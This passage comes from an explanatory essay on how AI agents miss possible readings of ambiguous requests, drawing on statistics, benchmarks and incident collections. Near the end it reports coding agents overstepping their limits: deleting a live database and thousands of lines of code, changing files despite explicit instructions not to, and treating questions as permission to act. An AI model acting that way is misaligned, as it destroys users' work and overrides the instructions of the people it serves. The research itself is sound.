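A comparison can also miss differences that are present in the samples. *Ambiguity Detection and Elimination in Automated Executable Process Modeling* (2026) describes a method that simulates different versions of a business process and checks whether their results differ. It can detect only ambiguities that affect the performance figures it monitors, on the inputs it samples. An agent that compared contact plans only by the number of entries left would likewise miss the difference between a merge and a deletion.

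### Estimating what has not appeared yet

Besides comparing the plans it has, the agent can use them to estimate how much it hasn't seen. Suppose its twenty plans fall into five groups: twelve delete by email, five delete by name, and three each do something that no other plan does. Because three of the twenty are one of a kind, a twenty-first plan could well do something new.

Statisticians call the probability that the next sample will be something not yet seen the *missing mass*. I. J. Good published a way to estimate it in 1953, based on work with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking, as *Besting Good–Turing* (2025) recounts. The Good–Turing estimate is the number of kinds seen exactly once, $N_1$, divided by the number of samples, $t$. With counts of 12, 5, 1, 1 and 1, it is

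$$\frac{N_1}{t} = \frac{3}{20} = 15\%.$$

The reason it works is fairly simple. Take a reading that the model produces with probability $p$. The probability that it appears exactly once in $t$ samples is $t\,p(1-p)^{t-1}$, because it can appear in any of $t$ positions and must be absent from the rest. Adding this up over all readings and dividing by $t$ gives the expected value of the estimate:

$$\sum p(1-p)^{t-1}.$$

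Each term is also the probability that a reading is absent from $t-1$ samples and then appears in the next one, so the sum is the expected missing mass after $t-1$ samples. This is nearly the quantity the agent needs.

The estimate holds only in expectation, so a single estimate can be well off. Suppose the model produces one reading 95% of the time and another 5% of the time. The rarer reading is absent from twenty samples with probability $0.95^{20}$, or about 36%. The agent then sees twenty identical plans and estimates a missing mass of zero, when it is really 5%. About 38% of the time, the rarer reading appears exactly once. The agent then estimates 5%, although it has seen both readings and the missing mass is zero. These errors nearly cancel over many runs, but that doesn't help an agent that has to act on a single run.

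Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, state a general limit on the error, which they take from earlier work by McAllester and Ortiz. With $N$ independent samples, the estimate is within

$$\frac{1}{N} + 2.42\sqrt{\frac{\ln(4/\gamma)}{N}}$$

of the true missing mass with probability at least $1 - \gamma$. For 95% confidence and twenty samples, this comes to about 1.18. A probability can't be off by more than 1, so the guarantee is empty. With 1,000 samples, the margin is about 0.16, and an estimate of 15% means that the missing mass is somewhere between 0 and 31%.

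The limit is so loose because it must hold for every possible distribution. An agent can get a sharper result by considering one reading at a time. A reading that the model produces 14% of the time has about a 95% probability of appearing at least once in twenty samples. A reading that it produces 1% of the time would need 299 samples for the same probability.

Rare readings can matter a lot when mistakes are serious. In the earlier calculation, a wrong deletion was worth $-5$, and the agent should have asked the user whenever the merge reading had a weight above $1/60$. If the model produces merge plans at that rate, the agent needs about 180 samples to have a 95% chance of seeing one. If a wrong deletion is worth $-100$, the threshold falls to about 0.1% and the agent needs about 3,000 samples for the same chance. Few users would wait that long for an agent to tidy their address book.

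The estimate also depends on how the agent collects and groups its samples. The samples have to be independent, so the agent can't use a single written list of readings. A model that writes a list avoids repeating itself, so every reading appears once and the formula gives 100% whether or not the list is complete. Broad groups hide differences between samples. If the agent groups together all plans that delete one entry from each pair, it will not notice that some keep the newer entry and others the fuller one.

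### Leaving room for "everything else"

A list of readings usually has no entry for the readings that are not on it. Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Seen*, add one. Their method builds on *conformal prediction*, which turns a model's guesses into a set that contains the right answer with a chosen probability, say 90%. It needs a stock of past cases with known right answers, which statisticians call calibration cases. With 99 of them, the standard procedure is as follows:

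1. For each calibration case, compute a score for how unlikely the right answer looked to the model.
2. Sort the 99 scores and take the 90th smallest as the threshold.
3. For a new case, put every candidate whose score is at or below the threshold into the set.

If the new case is of the same sort as the calibration cases, the score of its right answer is equally likely to fall in any of the 100 places in the combined order. It has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, which puts the right answer in the set. This holds even if the model is bad, although a bad model will produce large sets.

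This works well when someone can list all the candidates in advance. When the candidates are samples from a language model, the right answer may not be among them, in which case no threshold can add it to the set. Noorani and colleagues therefore add an "everything else" label, covering every answer the model hasn't produced. A sampled answer gets a score of 1 minus its estimated probability. "Everything else" gets a score of 2 minus the estimated missing mass, so it enters the set only after all the sampled answers.

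In the contacts example, the estimated missing mass is 15%, which leaves 85% to divide among the five groups of plans in proportion to their counts. Deleting by email gets 51% and a score of 0.49, deleting by name gets 21% and a score of 0.79, and the three one-off readings each get about 4% and a score of 0.96. The set holds only the two common readings at a threshold of 0.8 and all five at 0.97. "Everything else" has a score of 1.85, so it enters only if the threshold is at least that high. Its inclusion would be a good reason for the agent to ask an open question, or at least to offer the user "none of these".

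The threshold comes from the calibration cases and rises above 1 only if the right answer was missing from the samples in at least 10 of the 99. The method therefore accounts for how often the model has failed to produce what people wanted, which the agent could not learn from its twenty plans.

Noorani and colleagues tested the method on question-answering and reasoning tasks. They wanted to use the "everything else" label as little as possible while keeping the guarantee, because a set that includes it rules nothing out. On a collection of mathematics problems with a target of 95%, their method included the label in 16% of cases, compared with 70% and 61% for two earlier methods they had adapted to use it. They note that their estimates can be noisy when the model produces very few samples.

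The method can miss an assumption that all the samples share. If all twenty plans delete the same entries, the estimated missing mass is zero and "everything else" scores 2, the highest possible score. That label then enters the set only if the threshold is also 2, which requires at least 10 of the 99 calibration cases in which the model's samples all agreed and the right answer was something else. If there were only five such cases, the agent gets no warning about the contacts. The guarantee still holds, because it is an average over all cases and allows the set to miss the right answer in 10% of them. Those misses can include nearly every case in which all the samples agree on a wrong answer.

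### Connecting samples to users

The Good–Turing estimate and the sampled part of Noorani and colleagues' method both describe the model's own output. Noorani and colleagues keep this separate from the true distribution of right answers, and the difference matters a great deal for readings. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the agent's plans and its users' intentions are distributed like this:

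| Reading of "remove the duplicate contacts" | Share of the agent's plans | Share of users who mean it |
|---|---|---|
| Delete, matching by email | 70% | 30% |
| Delete, matching by name | 30% | 20% |
| Merge, matching by email | 0% | 50% |

After twenty plans, the agent will almost certainly have seen both kinds of deletion several times, and it will estimate the missing mass at zero. That estimate is correct for the agent's own output. But half of its users mean something it will never produce under this procedure, and generating more plans would not reveal that.

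The zero in the table is an extreme case, and a real model would probably write a merge plan now and then. That helps only if the agent draws enough samples to see one. If 0.1% of its plans are merges, there is a 98% chance that twenty samples will include none.

Labelled cases can reveal the gap. If the agent's developer had 99 past requests like this one, with a record of what each user meant, in about half of them the user would turn out to have meant a merge that the agent never proposed. The threshold would then rise to 2, and every set would include "everything else".

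A developer can also apply the Good–Turing estimate directly to labelled cases. *Conformal Inference for Open-Set and Imbalanced Classification* (2025) describes a method with a "joker" label, which stands for every category that hasn't yet occurred in the labelled data. Suppose the developer has 200 requests to remove duplicates, each labelled with the meaning the user confirmed, and four of those meanings occur only once. The chance that the next user means something new is then about $4/200$, or 2%. The agent applied the same formula to its plans, but these samples come from users, so the estimate is about users.

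Labels of this kind are hard to get. The guarantee holds only if new requests are of the same sort as the labelled ones, and users may ask an agent for something nobody has asked for before. A developer with 200 confirmed meanings for one common request may have none for most others.

The labels also have to record what users meant, not just whether they complained. The user who lost 25 notes may not complain for months. If the developer counts that silence as approval, the case goes into the calibration data as a correct deletion by email. With enough such cases, the merge reading disappears from the users' column of the table too, and the calibrated set will leave it out despite an apparent 90% guarantee.

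## Which readings do current models leave out?

A developer without hundreds of confirmed meanings can still write requests with two known readings and see which readings a model reports. In *Text-to-SQL Models Make Choices Without Saying So* (November 2026), Xu, Lin and Ma did this with questions about databases. They tested four current models, which often left out a reading they could have carried out.

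A text-to-SQL system turns a question in everyday language into a query in SQL, the standard database language, and returns the result. Many users never look at the query. They will notice if it crashes, but not if it returns a plausible number that answers a question they didn't mean to ask.

Take a request for the "average rental price per day" of a store's films. Suppose the store has two films, one that rents at \$6 for two days and one that rents at \$6 for six days. Reading A works out each film's daily price and averages the results. Reading B divides the average price by the average rental period:

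$$A = \frac{6/2 + 6/6}{2} = \frac{3 + 1}{2} = 2.00, \qquad B = \frac{(6+6)/2}{(2+6)/2} = \frac{6}{4} = 1.50.$$

Both answers are valid. The daily price of a typical film is \$2.00, and the store earns \$1.50 per day of rental if both films are rented equally often. On the film database that Xu and colleagues used, the two readings gave different results for every film rating. All four models returned A. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna mentioned that there was a choice, but only Sonnet also returned B.

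Choices like this one can matter a lot. Xu and colleagues cite an influential economics study that found high public debt slows growth. The study averaged growth within each country and then across countries, so a country with one year of high debt counted as much as a country with many. Correcting the data and counting every year equally changed the average growth rate for high-debt countries from -0.1% to 2.2% a year.

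### Three requests that differ in one choice

A model that returns only A may be unable to compute B, or able to compute it but not return it. To tell these cases apart, the researchers wrote three versions of each request. One specifies "the average of each film's daily price", which only A satisfies. Another specifies the average price divided by the average duration, which only B satisfies. The open version uses the phrase "average rental price per day" and leaves the choice between A and B to the model. The rest of the wording is the same in all three.

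A model that gets a specific request wrong can't carry out that reading. If it gets both specific requests right but returns only one reading for the open request, it has left out a reading it can carry out. If it raises the choice in reply to a specific request, it is over-asking about something the wording has already settled.

All three versions came with the same prompt, which instructed the model to state any important assumption that the request didn't settle and to supply queries for other readings that the request supported. Most users don't explicitly ask a model to list other readings.

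The researchers' software, SpecBridge, built these sets of requests on 12 databases. It took the types of choice from questions that models had failed because of the wording in existing benchmarks (standard collections of test questions). Two of the researchers reviewed 307 candidate sets without seeing any model's answers, and kept the 232 in which a reasonable analyst could mean either reading. The results below cover only the 204 sets with types of choice on which the reference answers in existing benchmarks also differ. A program ran every query and compared the result with the correct one.

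### Most of the missing readings were within reach

The models correctly answered 80–98% of the specific requests, which spelled out a single reading. Among the sets where a model could compute both readings, Sonnet returned both for the open request in 58%, GPT-6 Sol in 48%, Claude Haiku 4.5 in 31% and GPT-6 Luna in 15%. In 72–94% of the sets where a model missed a reading, it computed that reading correctly when the request spelled it out.

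The models left out some answers even when they had noticed the other reading. They said that the choice was open in 38–70% of all sets, sometimes without supplying a query for the other reading. A user can learn from such a note that another reading exists, but a divergence check also requires that reading's result.

The models almost never raised a choice that the wording had settled. On the specific requests, each model did so in at most one of 204 replies. They could probably report many more readings before users found this tiresome.

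The results were more evenly split on AMBROSIA, an earlier collection of ambiguous database questions by Saparina and Lapata, where the models could compute 49–66% of the readings they had missed. AMBROSIA's ambiguities come from the wording, such as which words a phrase goes with, rather than from the calculation, as in SpecBridge.

Repeated sampling rarely produced the second reading, as the earlier results on repeated errors would suggest. The researchers drew five queries from each model on 55 randomly chosen sets, without asking for explanations, and no model's queries covered both readings in more than 14 sets. When Sonnet was asked once for an explanation that included other readings, its reply contained both in 34.

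### Ties, counts and cutoffs

Models reported both readings much more often for some types of choice than for others. Sonnet returned both for 68% of the sets about the level of averaging, as in the film example, but for only 43% of the sets about what to count (say, patients or their lab records).

A request for the ten largest values doesn't specify what to do if the tenth and eleventh are equal. The usual SQL command for such a request, `LIMIT 10`, keeps ten rows and silently drops the rest. For ties, the model returned both readings in only one of 22 sets, and no other model did better.

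Requests with a cutoff were the exception. Most of them gave a value "as the cutoff" without specifying whether the value itself counts. For these requests, the four models together returned both the strict and the inclusive reading in 115 of the 159 cases where they could compute both.

Xu and colleagues suggest that the difference is whether the user's wording hints at the choice. A reader who sees "as the cutoff" can easily wonder which side the value falls on. A request for the top ten contains no hint of ties, so the choice becomes apparent only when someone writes the query. If this is right, models will tend to leave out readings that depend on a detail of how they carry out the job. The contacts example involves such a choice, because "remove the duplicate contacts" contains no hint that the two entries may hold different notes.

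Users can't easily guess which reading a model has used when it doesn't state one, either. On 61 sets about ties and counts, the models' main answers followed the convention of existing benchmarks in 76–91% of the cases where they matched either reading. The conventional reading also has the simpler query, so the models may favor it out of convention or because it is simpler. On real questions of the same two types from BIRD, a widely used benchmark, the preference reversed, with 90 answers matching the unconventional reading and 37 matching the conventional one.

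### Stated readings matched the queries

An agent can also state one reading and carry out another, as in the example of the script that compared only part of each email address. But when a model stated its reading here, Claude Opus 5.5 judged that the statement matched the model's query in 99–100% of replies.

This is good evidence that models answering database questions act on the readings they state. But it covers only replies that stated a reading, and the conditions made consistency easier because the model wrote the explanation and the query together, and a query is short and exact. An agent that writes out its readings and then works for an hour has many more chances to depart from them.

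### Being able to carry out a reading and bringing it up

If a model can't carry out a reading, listing it does little good. The user needs a more capable model, or the same model with more information. Suppose the user's office uses "duplicates" to mean the entries that a colleague tagged last spring. An agent couldn't work that out from the words alone, but it might find the meaning in the office's emails, or the user might mention it in reply to an open question.

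A model that can carry out a reading but doesn't list it may not need more capability. Any current agent, for example, can merge two contacts when a user tells it to. The developer can instead change the prompt, add a separate step for listing readings, or train the model to report them. Larger models do seem to do somewhat better. The larger model in each family returned both readings two to three times as often as the smaller one, but Sonnet still left one out in four of ten sets where it could compute both.

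The SpecBridge results probably overstate slightly how close the models came to finding the missing readings, because a specific request gives the model the reading. Writing a query for the average price divided by the average duration is easier than realizing that "average rental price per day" could mean that. When a model computes a reading on request but doesn't offer it, it may have considered the reading and left it out, or it may never have considered it. A better prompt may be enough in the first case, but in the second the model has to search for readings.

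Pu and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 tasks with details missing and a simulated user it could ask. When a note said that the user was sitting with the agent and waiting to answer, the model asked 266 questions in 300 attempts. When the note said that the user was very busy and that the agent should interrupt only to avoid a factual failure, it asked 124. Being able to ask raised its average score by 25.6 percentage points with the first note and by 16.7 with the second. The model was the same both times, so it could notice some of the gaps it didn't ask about when the user was busy.

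### Deciding first, then answering

Xu and colleagues also built a method for getting models to report more readings, which they call Decide-Then-Answer:

1. The model lists the readings of the request and writes each one out as a complete request that has only that reading.
2. If there is only one, the model answers it. If there are several, it answers each in a separate call, up to a maximum of four.
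3. The system runs all the queries, drops any that fail, and shows identical results only once.
4. The user sees the first answer, with the others as alternatives.

This is a divergence check, except that when the results differ, the system shows them instead of asking which reading the user meant.

The researchers compared it with other approaches on 111 of their open requests. The table also gives precision, the share of returned queries that were correct when the request was specific.

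| Method | Both readings returned, Sonnet 5.5 | Both readings returned, GPT-6 Sol | Precision, Sonnet 5.5 | Precision, GPT-6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single answer | 0 of 111 | 0 of 111 | 98.2% | 82.9% |
| One prompt that allows several queries | 64 of 111 | 47 of 111 | 94.6% | 83.3% |
| The same prompt, three times | 72 of 111 | 60 of 111 | 92.0% | 82.6% |
| Decide-Then-Answer | 78 of 111 | 62 of 111 | 96.1% | 93.7% |

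The researchers report a gain of 63 percentage points over a single answer, which scores zero by definition because it can't contain two readings. Commercial database assistants give either a single answer or none. The gain is about 13 points over the prompt that allows several queries and under 4 points over three runs of that prompt, though the three runs were less precise and took slightly more calls to the model.

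Even with a step devoted to listing readings, Sonnet failed to return both readings in 33 of the 111 cases and GPT-6 Sol in 49. In some of these cases the model listed a reading but failed to compute it. But both models could nearly always do the computation when the request was specific, so they probably never listed most of the missing readings.

Writing each reading out as a complete request was important. An earlier method by Saparina and Lapata instead writes each reading as a short question and answers it. On the same open requests, their method returned both readings in only 10 cases with Sonnet and 35 with GPT-6 Sol, because the short questions dropped other parts of the request.

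The same problem can return after the user has chosen a reading, because many systems then rewrite the whole request around that choice. Xu and colleagues tested 363 readings and found that rewriting lowered the share of correct answers by 8.5 to 10.5 percentage points, compared with leaving the request unchanged and adding one clause. The rewritten request usually kept the user's choice but lost something else, such as a formula or a column. If the user answers "email", the agent is therefore better off keeping the original instruction word for word and adding "match by email address" at the end.

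### Showing the answers or asking the user

The researchers compared Decide-Then-Answer with asking a clarifying question by simulating a user who has one reading in mind. If the first reply contains the answer for that reading, the conversation ends. Otherwise the user states the reading and the model tries again. Decide-Then-Answer needed 40.8 fewer user turns per 100 requests on the SpecBridge sets, and 35.0 fewer on a mix of AMBROSIA questions, one in five of which was ambiguous. It also ended with the right answer in 3.4 and 9.1 more requests per 100, respectively, because a user who already has the right answer doesn't need a second attempt that could go wrong. It required 1.1 to 1.5 extra calls to the model per request.

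For database questions, this is a strong case for showing the answers. It is less strong for real users, who have to work out whether \$2.00 or \$1.50 is the figure they wanted, while the simulated user always recognized its own reading. That assumption also hides the effect of a missing reading, because a real user who sees one plausible number may use it, instead of objecting at once as the simulated user does when the right answer isn't shown.

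An agent that acts can't copy the method directly, because it can't both delete a contact and keep it. It could show the user a preview of each reading's result without saving anything. Whether it shows previews or asks a question, the agent covers only the readings it has listed. In this experiment, both approaches used the same first step to decide whether the request was open, so both left out any choice that step missed.

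### Instruction tuning narrows the range

Training may be part of why models settle on one reading. Developers first train a *base model* to continue text of all kinds, then train it further to follow instructions, which is called *instruction tuning*. *Evaluating Chinese Ambiguity Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mo, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compared base and tuned versions of the same models by having each translate Chinese sentences into English 50 times.

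One of the phrases can mean either "the cat that protects its owner" or "protect the owner's cat". The base version of Qwen3-8B used the first meaning in 36% of its translations and the second in 46%, and the rest were unclear or of poor quality. The tuned version used the first meaning every time, while the tuned version of the larger Qwen3-14B always used the second. Someone who sampled either tuned model 50 times would have concluded that the phrase was clear, but the meaning they found would have depended on the model.

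The researchers also measured variety across their whole collection with semantic entropy. For Qwen2.5-7B, instruction tuning cut it from 1.61 to 0.44 on ambiguous sentences and from 1.31 to 0.38 on unambiguous ones, where much of the variety was presumably noise. Across the five models they tested both with and without tuning, entropy was 19–24% higher on ambiguous sentences than on unambiguous ones before tuning, and 16–33% higher after it. The tuned models still respond to ambiguity, but they vary so little that a handful of samples will often contain only one reading.

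Base models miss readings too, so going back to one would not solve the problem. Another phrase can mean "it protects the weak" or "it is the weak who protect". The second meaning is grammatical but unusual, and none of the eight models in that comparison, base or tuned, produced a usable translation with that meaning. Mo and colleagues think this is because people write much more often about protecting the weak than about the weak protecting others.

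A model can also find a second reading and then reject it. When Qwen3-32B had to decide whether a phrase about damaged machinery was ambiguous, it wrote out two meanings: all the machines that are damaged, and machines that are damaged all the way through. It then judged the first more natural and concluded that the phrase was not ambiguous. An agent that reasons this way will leave out a reading it had already found.

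These models have at most 32 billion parameters and come from one family, so the exact figures may not hold for the best models of late 2026. SpecBridge's four models have no public base versions to compare with, and the results don't show that tuning caused their omissions.

### Agents that act

Database queries of this kind only read data, but in *AGENTABSTAIN*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested agents with tools that can send, delete and pay, in 42 simulated environments. They wrote 263 pairs of tasks. One task in each pair is clear, and the agent should carry it out. The other differs by a single change that gives the agent a reason to stop, so it should refuse or ask before doing anything consequential.

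An agent passes a pair only if it gets both versions right, so an agent that always acts or always stops scores zero. An agent that acts at random with probability $p$ gets both right with probability $p(1-p)$, which is at most 25%. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest among 17 models from 2026 and earlier, with 59.5%.

In 30 of the pairs, the model should stop because the instruction is ambiguous. "Clean up my Gmail", for example, could mean archiving, deleting or unsubscribing. The models passed between 19% and 53% of these pairs, and Gemini 3.1 Pro passed only 33%. They usually succeeded on the clear version, where their success rate was on average 37 percentage points higher than on the ambiguous one, so the main difficulty was stopping. With only 30 pairs and one attempt at each, a difference of a few points between two models means little.

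Liu and colleagues also describe five cases in detail. They include "finalize", which could mean saving a document or sending it, "reconcile", which could mean writing a report or placing an order, and "clear", which could mean archiving or deleting. No model pointed out the ambiguity in any of the five. Claude Opus 4.7 took "finalize" to mean saving the document, which did no harm, but nothing suggests it considered sending it. The researchers picked these cases as illustrations, so the cases don't show how often models fail to point out an ambiguity.

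AgentAbstain can't show whether an agent missed a reading. An agent that sends the document may never have thought of saving it, or may have considered both and chosen to send it. SpecBridge can at least show that the model was able to carry out the reading it omitted.

Pu and colleagues' LHAW tests a related weakness by deleting details from longer tasks. Its 285 tasks come from three existing benchmarks, and the missing details include what to produce, which limits apply and where the data is.

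Claude Opus 4.5 had completed all 100 tasks in a set that involved many different tools when it was given full instructions. A task counted as a success if at least one of three attempts worked. With details missing, it completed 47% of the tasks, and 78% when it could ask questions. Being able to ask also raised GPT-5.2's success rate from 42% to 74% and Gemini 3 Flash's from 44% to 65%.

How often a model asked questions could vary widely with the kind of work. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 73% of its attempts at tool-use tasks but in only 11% of its attempts at software repairs, where asking did not improve its success rate. Useful questions were available on those repairs, since GPT-5.2 asked in 81% of its attempts at them and its success rate rose from 69% to 91%.

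Pu and colleagues also tried replacing a detail with vague words instead of deleting it. This could be harder for agents. Given a phrase like "the file", they often confidently assumed they knew which file it was, whereas a deleted detail sometimes prompted them to ask. SpecBridge's cutoffs and ties fit this pattern. Agents seem to notice missing information when the wording looks incomplete, and an instruction like "remove the duplicate contacts" looks complete.

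### What these benchmarks cannot count

To score a list of readings, a researcher needs to know which readings belong on it. Each of these benchmarks uses a set of readings, gaps or reasons to stop that its makers wrote or approved, so a reading they missed either has no effect on the score or lowers the score of a model that lists it.

BIRD's makers wrote only one correct query for each question, so its scoring can mark a valid reading wrong. For "Who is the tallest superhero?", that query returns one hero, although two are tied for the greatest height. All four models in Xu and colleagues' study returned both heroes, which BIRD scores as wrong. The researchers found 79 questions with a second valid reading that changes the answer. When they accepted either reading, the models' accuracy on those questions rose from 25% to 57%.

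SpecBridge corrects this by accepting two readings, but it gives no credit for a third. It also tests one choice at a time, but a real request may leave several open. Claude Opus 5.5 proposed the choice for most sets, starting from a library of known types, and people then removed the sets they found unconvincing. This process can filter out bad readings but is unlikely to add one that both the model and the reviewers overlooked.

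AgentAbstain was built in a similar way. GPT-5.4 wrote the tasks and Claude Sonnet 4.6 checked them. Three people then reviewed a sample of 100 pairs and rated 94–98% of them well designed. If the supposedly clear version of a task contains an ambiguity that the models and reviewers all missed, an agent that notices it and stops to ask will fail the pair.

In LHAW, the simulated user answers only questions about the deleted details and tells the agent to use its best judgment on everything else, so a good question about another gap gets no useful answer. The researchers also set the mix of tasks so that half of the 100 tool-use tasks are ones that agents always failed without the missing detail. The fall from 100% to 47% therefore doesn't estimate how often missing details matter in ordinary use.

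Because of these limits, the measured share of requests for which a model lists every valid reading can be too high but not too low, since a model that lists every reading on the answer sheet gets full marks even if others exist. The measured share of valid readings that a model lists can be too high or too low, since the model may have listed a valid reading that isn't on the sheet.

If a benchmark item for "remove the duplicate contacts" listed only the two deletion readings, the agent in the example would score 100% on both measures.

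## Does the check fail most where harm is greatest?

The user who answered "email" and still lost 25 notes might conclude that the divergence check fails just when it matters. That complaint can mean that most of the harm left after a check comes from readings missing from the list, that severe misreadings are missing more often than mild ones, or that people become less careful once a check has passed.

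The claim about leftover harm follows from arithmetic and holds for any fairly good check. The evidence on severity is inconclusive. There is decent evidence that people relax after a clarifying question, but it comes from low-stakes tasks.

### What is left after a good check

A misreading occurs when the agent acts on a reading the user didn't intend. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent without a check would commit 1,000 harmful misreadings. With a check, the agent's list exposes 800 of them because it includes readings that differ on the point that matters. The agent then asks the user, which prevents 90% of those 800. The other 80 still happen, perhaps because the user answers in a hurry, and so do the 200 that the list didn't expose. Those 200 make up 71% of the 280 that remain.

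Now suppose better questions stop 99% of the exposed misreadings. Only 8 of those get through, so 208 remain, and 96% are unlisted. In general, if the list exposes a share $e$ of the harmful misreadings and questions stop a share $s$ of those, the share that remains is $1 - es$, and the unlisted part of the remainder is

$$\frac{1-e}{1-es}.$$

As $s$ approaches 1, the share of remaining misreadings that are unlisted approaches 100% for any list that misses anything. If a list exposed 990 of the 1,000 misreadings and the questions never failed, the ten left would all be unlisted.

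The agent commits 72 fewer harmful misreadings even though the percentage rises from 71% to 96%, so the rise is no argument against listing readings. It does show that further work would help most if it improved the list. Perfect questions would prevent only 8 of the remaining 208 misreadings, while a list that exposed 900 instead of 800 would prevent 99.

The same arithmetic applies to incident reports. If good divergence checks become common, nearly all the misreadings that still cause trouble will involve readings the agent never listed, even if lists omit mild and severe misreadings equally often. To show that lists omit severe ones more often, a researcher would also have to count the severe misreadings that checks stopped, which people rarely report because no harm occurred.

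### Are severe misreadings missed more often?

Whether the check fails most where harm is greatest can matter a great deal, even if the list exposes 80% of misreadings in every case. Suppose that 900 of the 1,000 misreadings are mild and cause 1 unit of harm each, while the other 100 are severe and cause 50 units each. As before, questions stop 90% of the exposed misreadings.

| Severe misreadings are missed | Mild ones missed | Severe ones missed | Harm from missed ones | Share of all harm the check prevents |
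|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less often than mild ones | 195 of 900 | 5 of 100 | 445 | 83% |
| Equally often | 180 of 900 | 20 of 100 | 1,180 | 72% |
| More often than mild ones | 150 of 900 | 50 of 100 | 2,650 | 50% |

A developer who measured only how many misreadings the list exposed would get the same score in all three rows.

One reason to expect the last row is that severe harm often depends on an unusual fact about the user's situation. In *What Breaks When LLMs Code?*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) describe a developer who told Claude Code to set up cloud infrastructure for a development dataset. The dataset was only 35 MB, but the agent never checked its size or the price tiers and chose a database that cost \$375 a month. Six months later the developer received a \$2,400 bill for an environment that should have cost about \$30. Nothing in the request looked dangerous. The September deletion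 of 48,218 files similarly depended on links the agent didn't know about.

Models' preference for conventional readings could make this worse. A reading probably becomes conventional partly because it works in most places, so it will do the most damage in an unusual one. There, the reading that would have prevented the damage is also the one the model is least likely to list.

There are also reasons to expect the opposite. Destructive actions are easy to notice, since a plan to delete 70 contacts contains the word "delete", which could prompt a model to consider gentler alternatives. Developers also train their models to be careful with such actions. Finally, an agent that lists only the choices it considers important will leave out mild readings on purpose, so a larger share of the missing readings will be harmless.

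But an agent can be careful with an action without listing the right reading. One that asks "Shall I delete these 70 entries?" may save the notes without having thought of a merge. This caution also depends on the command looking dangerous, and a command to create a database doesn't. My best guess from these arguments is that lists do better than average on severe harm that is visible in the command, and worse on severe harm that comes from the surroundings. We would need data to know how the two balance out.

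### What the incident collections record

Al Hasan and Biswas have the most useful collection, because it consists of first-hand reports. They gathered 16,586 issues, covering 13 models and coding tools, that users posted on GitHub, a site where developers share code and report problems. Three language models narrowed these to 789 candidates, and human reviewers confirmed 547 safety failures. The researchers graded each failure on a five-point scale, from trivial matters of style to immediate and irreversible harm. They rated 326 of the 547 high or critical, and 134 involved destructive operations. In one, an agent deleted 3,421 lines of working code, the product of 23 days of work.

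These numbers can't show whether agents fail to list severe misreadings more often than mild ones. Users often leave their exact instructions out of public reports, so Al Hasan and Biswas did not try to infer what part the instruction played. Working out which readings the agent had considered would be harder still. The collection also leans towards severe cases, because people are more likely to report a failure that hurt them and the reviewers removed ordinary bugs that had no effect on operations.

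The collection suggests that many serious failures have little to do with missing readings. In 221 of the 547 cases, the agent broke an explicit instruction. One developer wrote "Do NOT modify any existing code, only ADD new code", but the agent changed a configuration file anyway, and the system then failed to start. Listing more readings would probably not have helped.

Other collections have similar problems. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) covers 20,574 real coding sessions and records both the type of failure and how much damage it did. In about a tenth of the episodes it describes, the agent did more than the developer had asked, for instance by treating a question about the code as permission to change it. In 39% of those, the agent had also misread the developer's intent. But the label "misread intent" covers both agents that never thought of the right reading and agents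 that thought of it and chose another.

*The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) separates harm that happened from harm that researchers only showed was possible, a distinction that simple counts of "incidents" blur. In one of its examples, a coding agent on the platform Replit reportedly deleted a live database in July 2025 despite repeated instructions not to make changes. This looks like another case of an agent breaking an instruction rather than failing to list a possible reading of it. The registry also notes that general collections of AI incidents don't consistently record how an agent caused the harm.

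*Agent-Inflicted Damage*, from the security software company Cyera, advertises 188 cases in which AI agents caused damage without an attacker. That total doesn't show how many cases were severe or how many began with a misreading, so it isn't evidence for either answer.

None of these collections answers the question. An experiment could come closer by keeping the instruction fixed and changing only what is at stake. Researchers could tell an agent to "remove the duplicate contacts" from one address book whose duplicates are identical, one whose duplicates differ trivially, and one whose duplicates hold notes that exist nowhere else. They could then count how often the agent lists the merge reading for each. To test harm that comes from the surroundings, they would also need to vary how easily the agent could find the notes.

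### A fault tree with missing branches

A list can affect the people who look at it, whether or not the missing readings are the severe ones. The classic evidence is an experiment on incomplete lists that the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein published in 1978. Their paper, republished as *Fault Trees Sensitivity of estimated failure probabilities to problem representation* (2012), concerns fault trees, which are diagrams that group the things that could go wrong with a system.

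In a study described in *Facts vs. Fears*, Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980) showed college students a tree of reasons why a car might fail to start. The full version had six main branches (battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, engine and mischief) and a seventh for "all other problems". Two other groups saw versions with three of the six missing. Everyone estimated how many of every 100 starting failures belonged under each branch they saw.

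People who noticed the gaps should have moved the missing causes into "all other problems". The group with the full tree attributed 19.5% of failures to the starting system, 14.4% to ignition, 5.1% to mischief and 7.8% to other problems. A group without the first three branches should therefore have attributed 46.8% to other problems, but its estimate was 14.0%. The researchers repeated part of the experiment with professional mechanics, who averaged about 15 years of experience.

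| Group | People | Share given to "all other problems" | Share expected if they had noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students, full tree | 93 | 7.8% | – |
| Students, without starting, ignition and mischief | 29 | 14.0% | 46.8% |
| Students, without battery, fuel and engine | 26 | 22.7% | 61.1% |
| Mechanics, full tree | 13 | 6.0% | – |
| Mechanics, without starting, ignition and mischief | 16 | 21.5% | 44.1% |

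Most of the missing share went to the branches still on the page. When the tree shown to students left out the starting, ignition and mischief branches, the estimate for the battery rose from 26.4% to 43.2%. The mechanics, of whom there were very few, did somewhat better than the students but still gave "all other problems" less than half the share it should have had. In a second study, Slovic and colleagues got the same result and also found that people who saw a shortened tree thought starting failures of any kind were less likely.

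The instructions had warned participants that the categories "probably don't cover all possibilities". Even with that warning and an open category, participants did not allow for what was missing. An agent that adds "none of these" to its question lets the user object, but the option may not prompt them to think of an objection.

Psychologists have since argued about why this happens. *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees* (Russo and Kolzow, 1994) tested three explanations. People may fail to think of the missing causes, they may be unsure which heading each cause belongs under, or they may trust that whoever drew the tree included the important ones. The third explanation would be the most worrying when an agent writes the list, because a user has good reason to think that an agent that gives exact counts has checked thoroughly.

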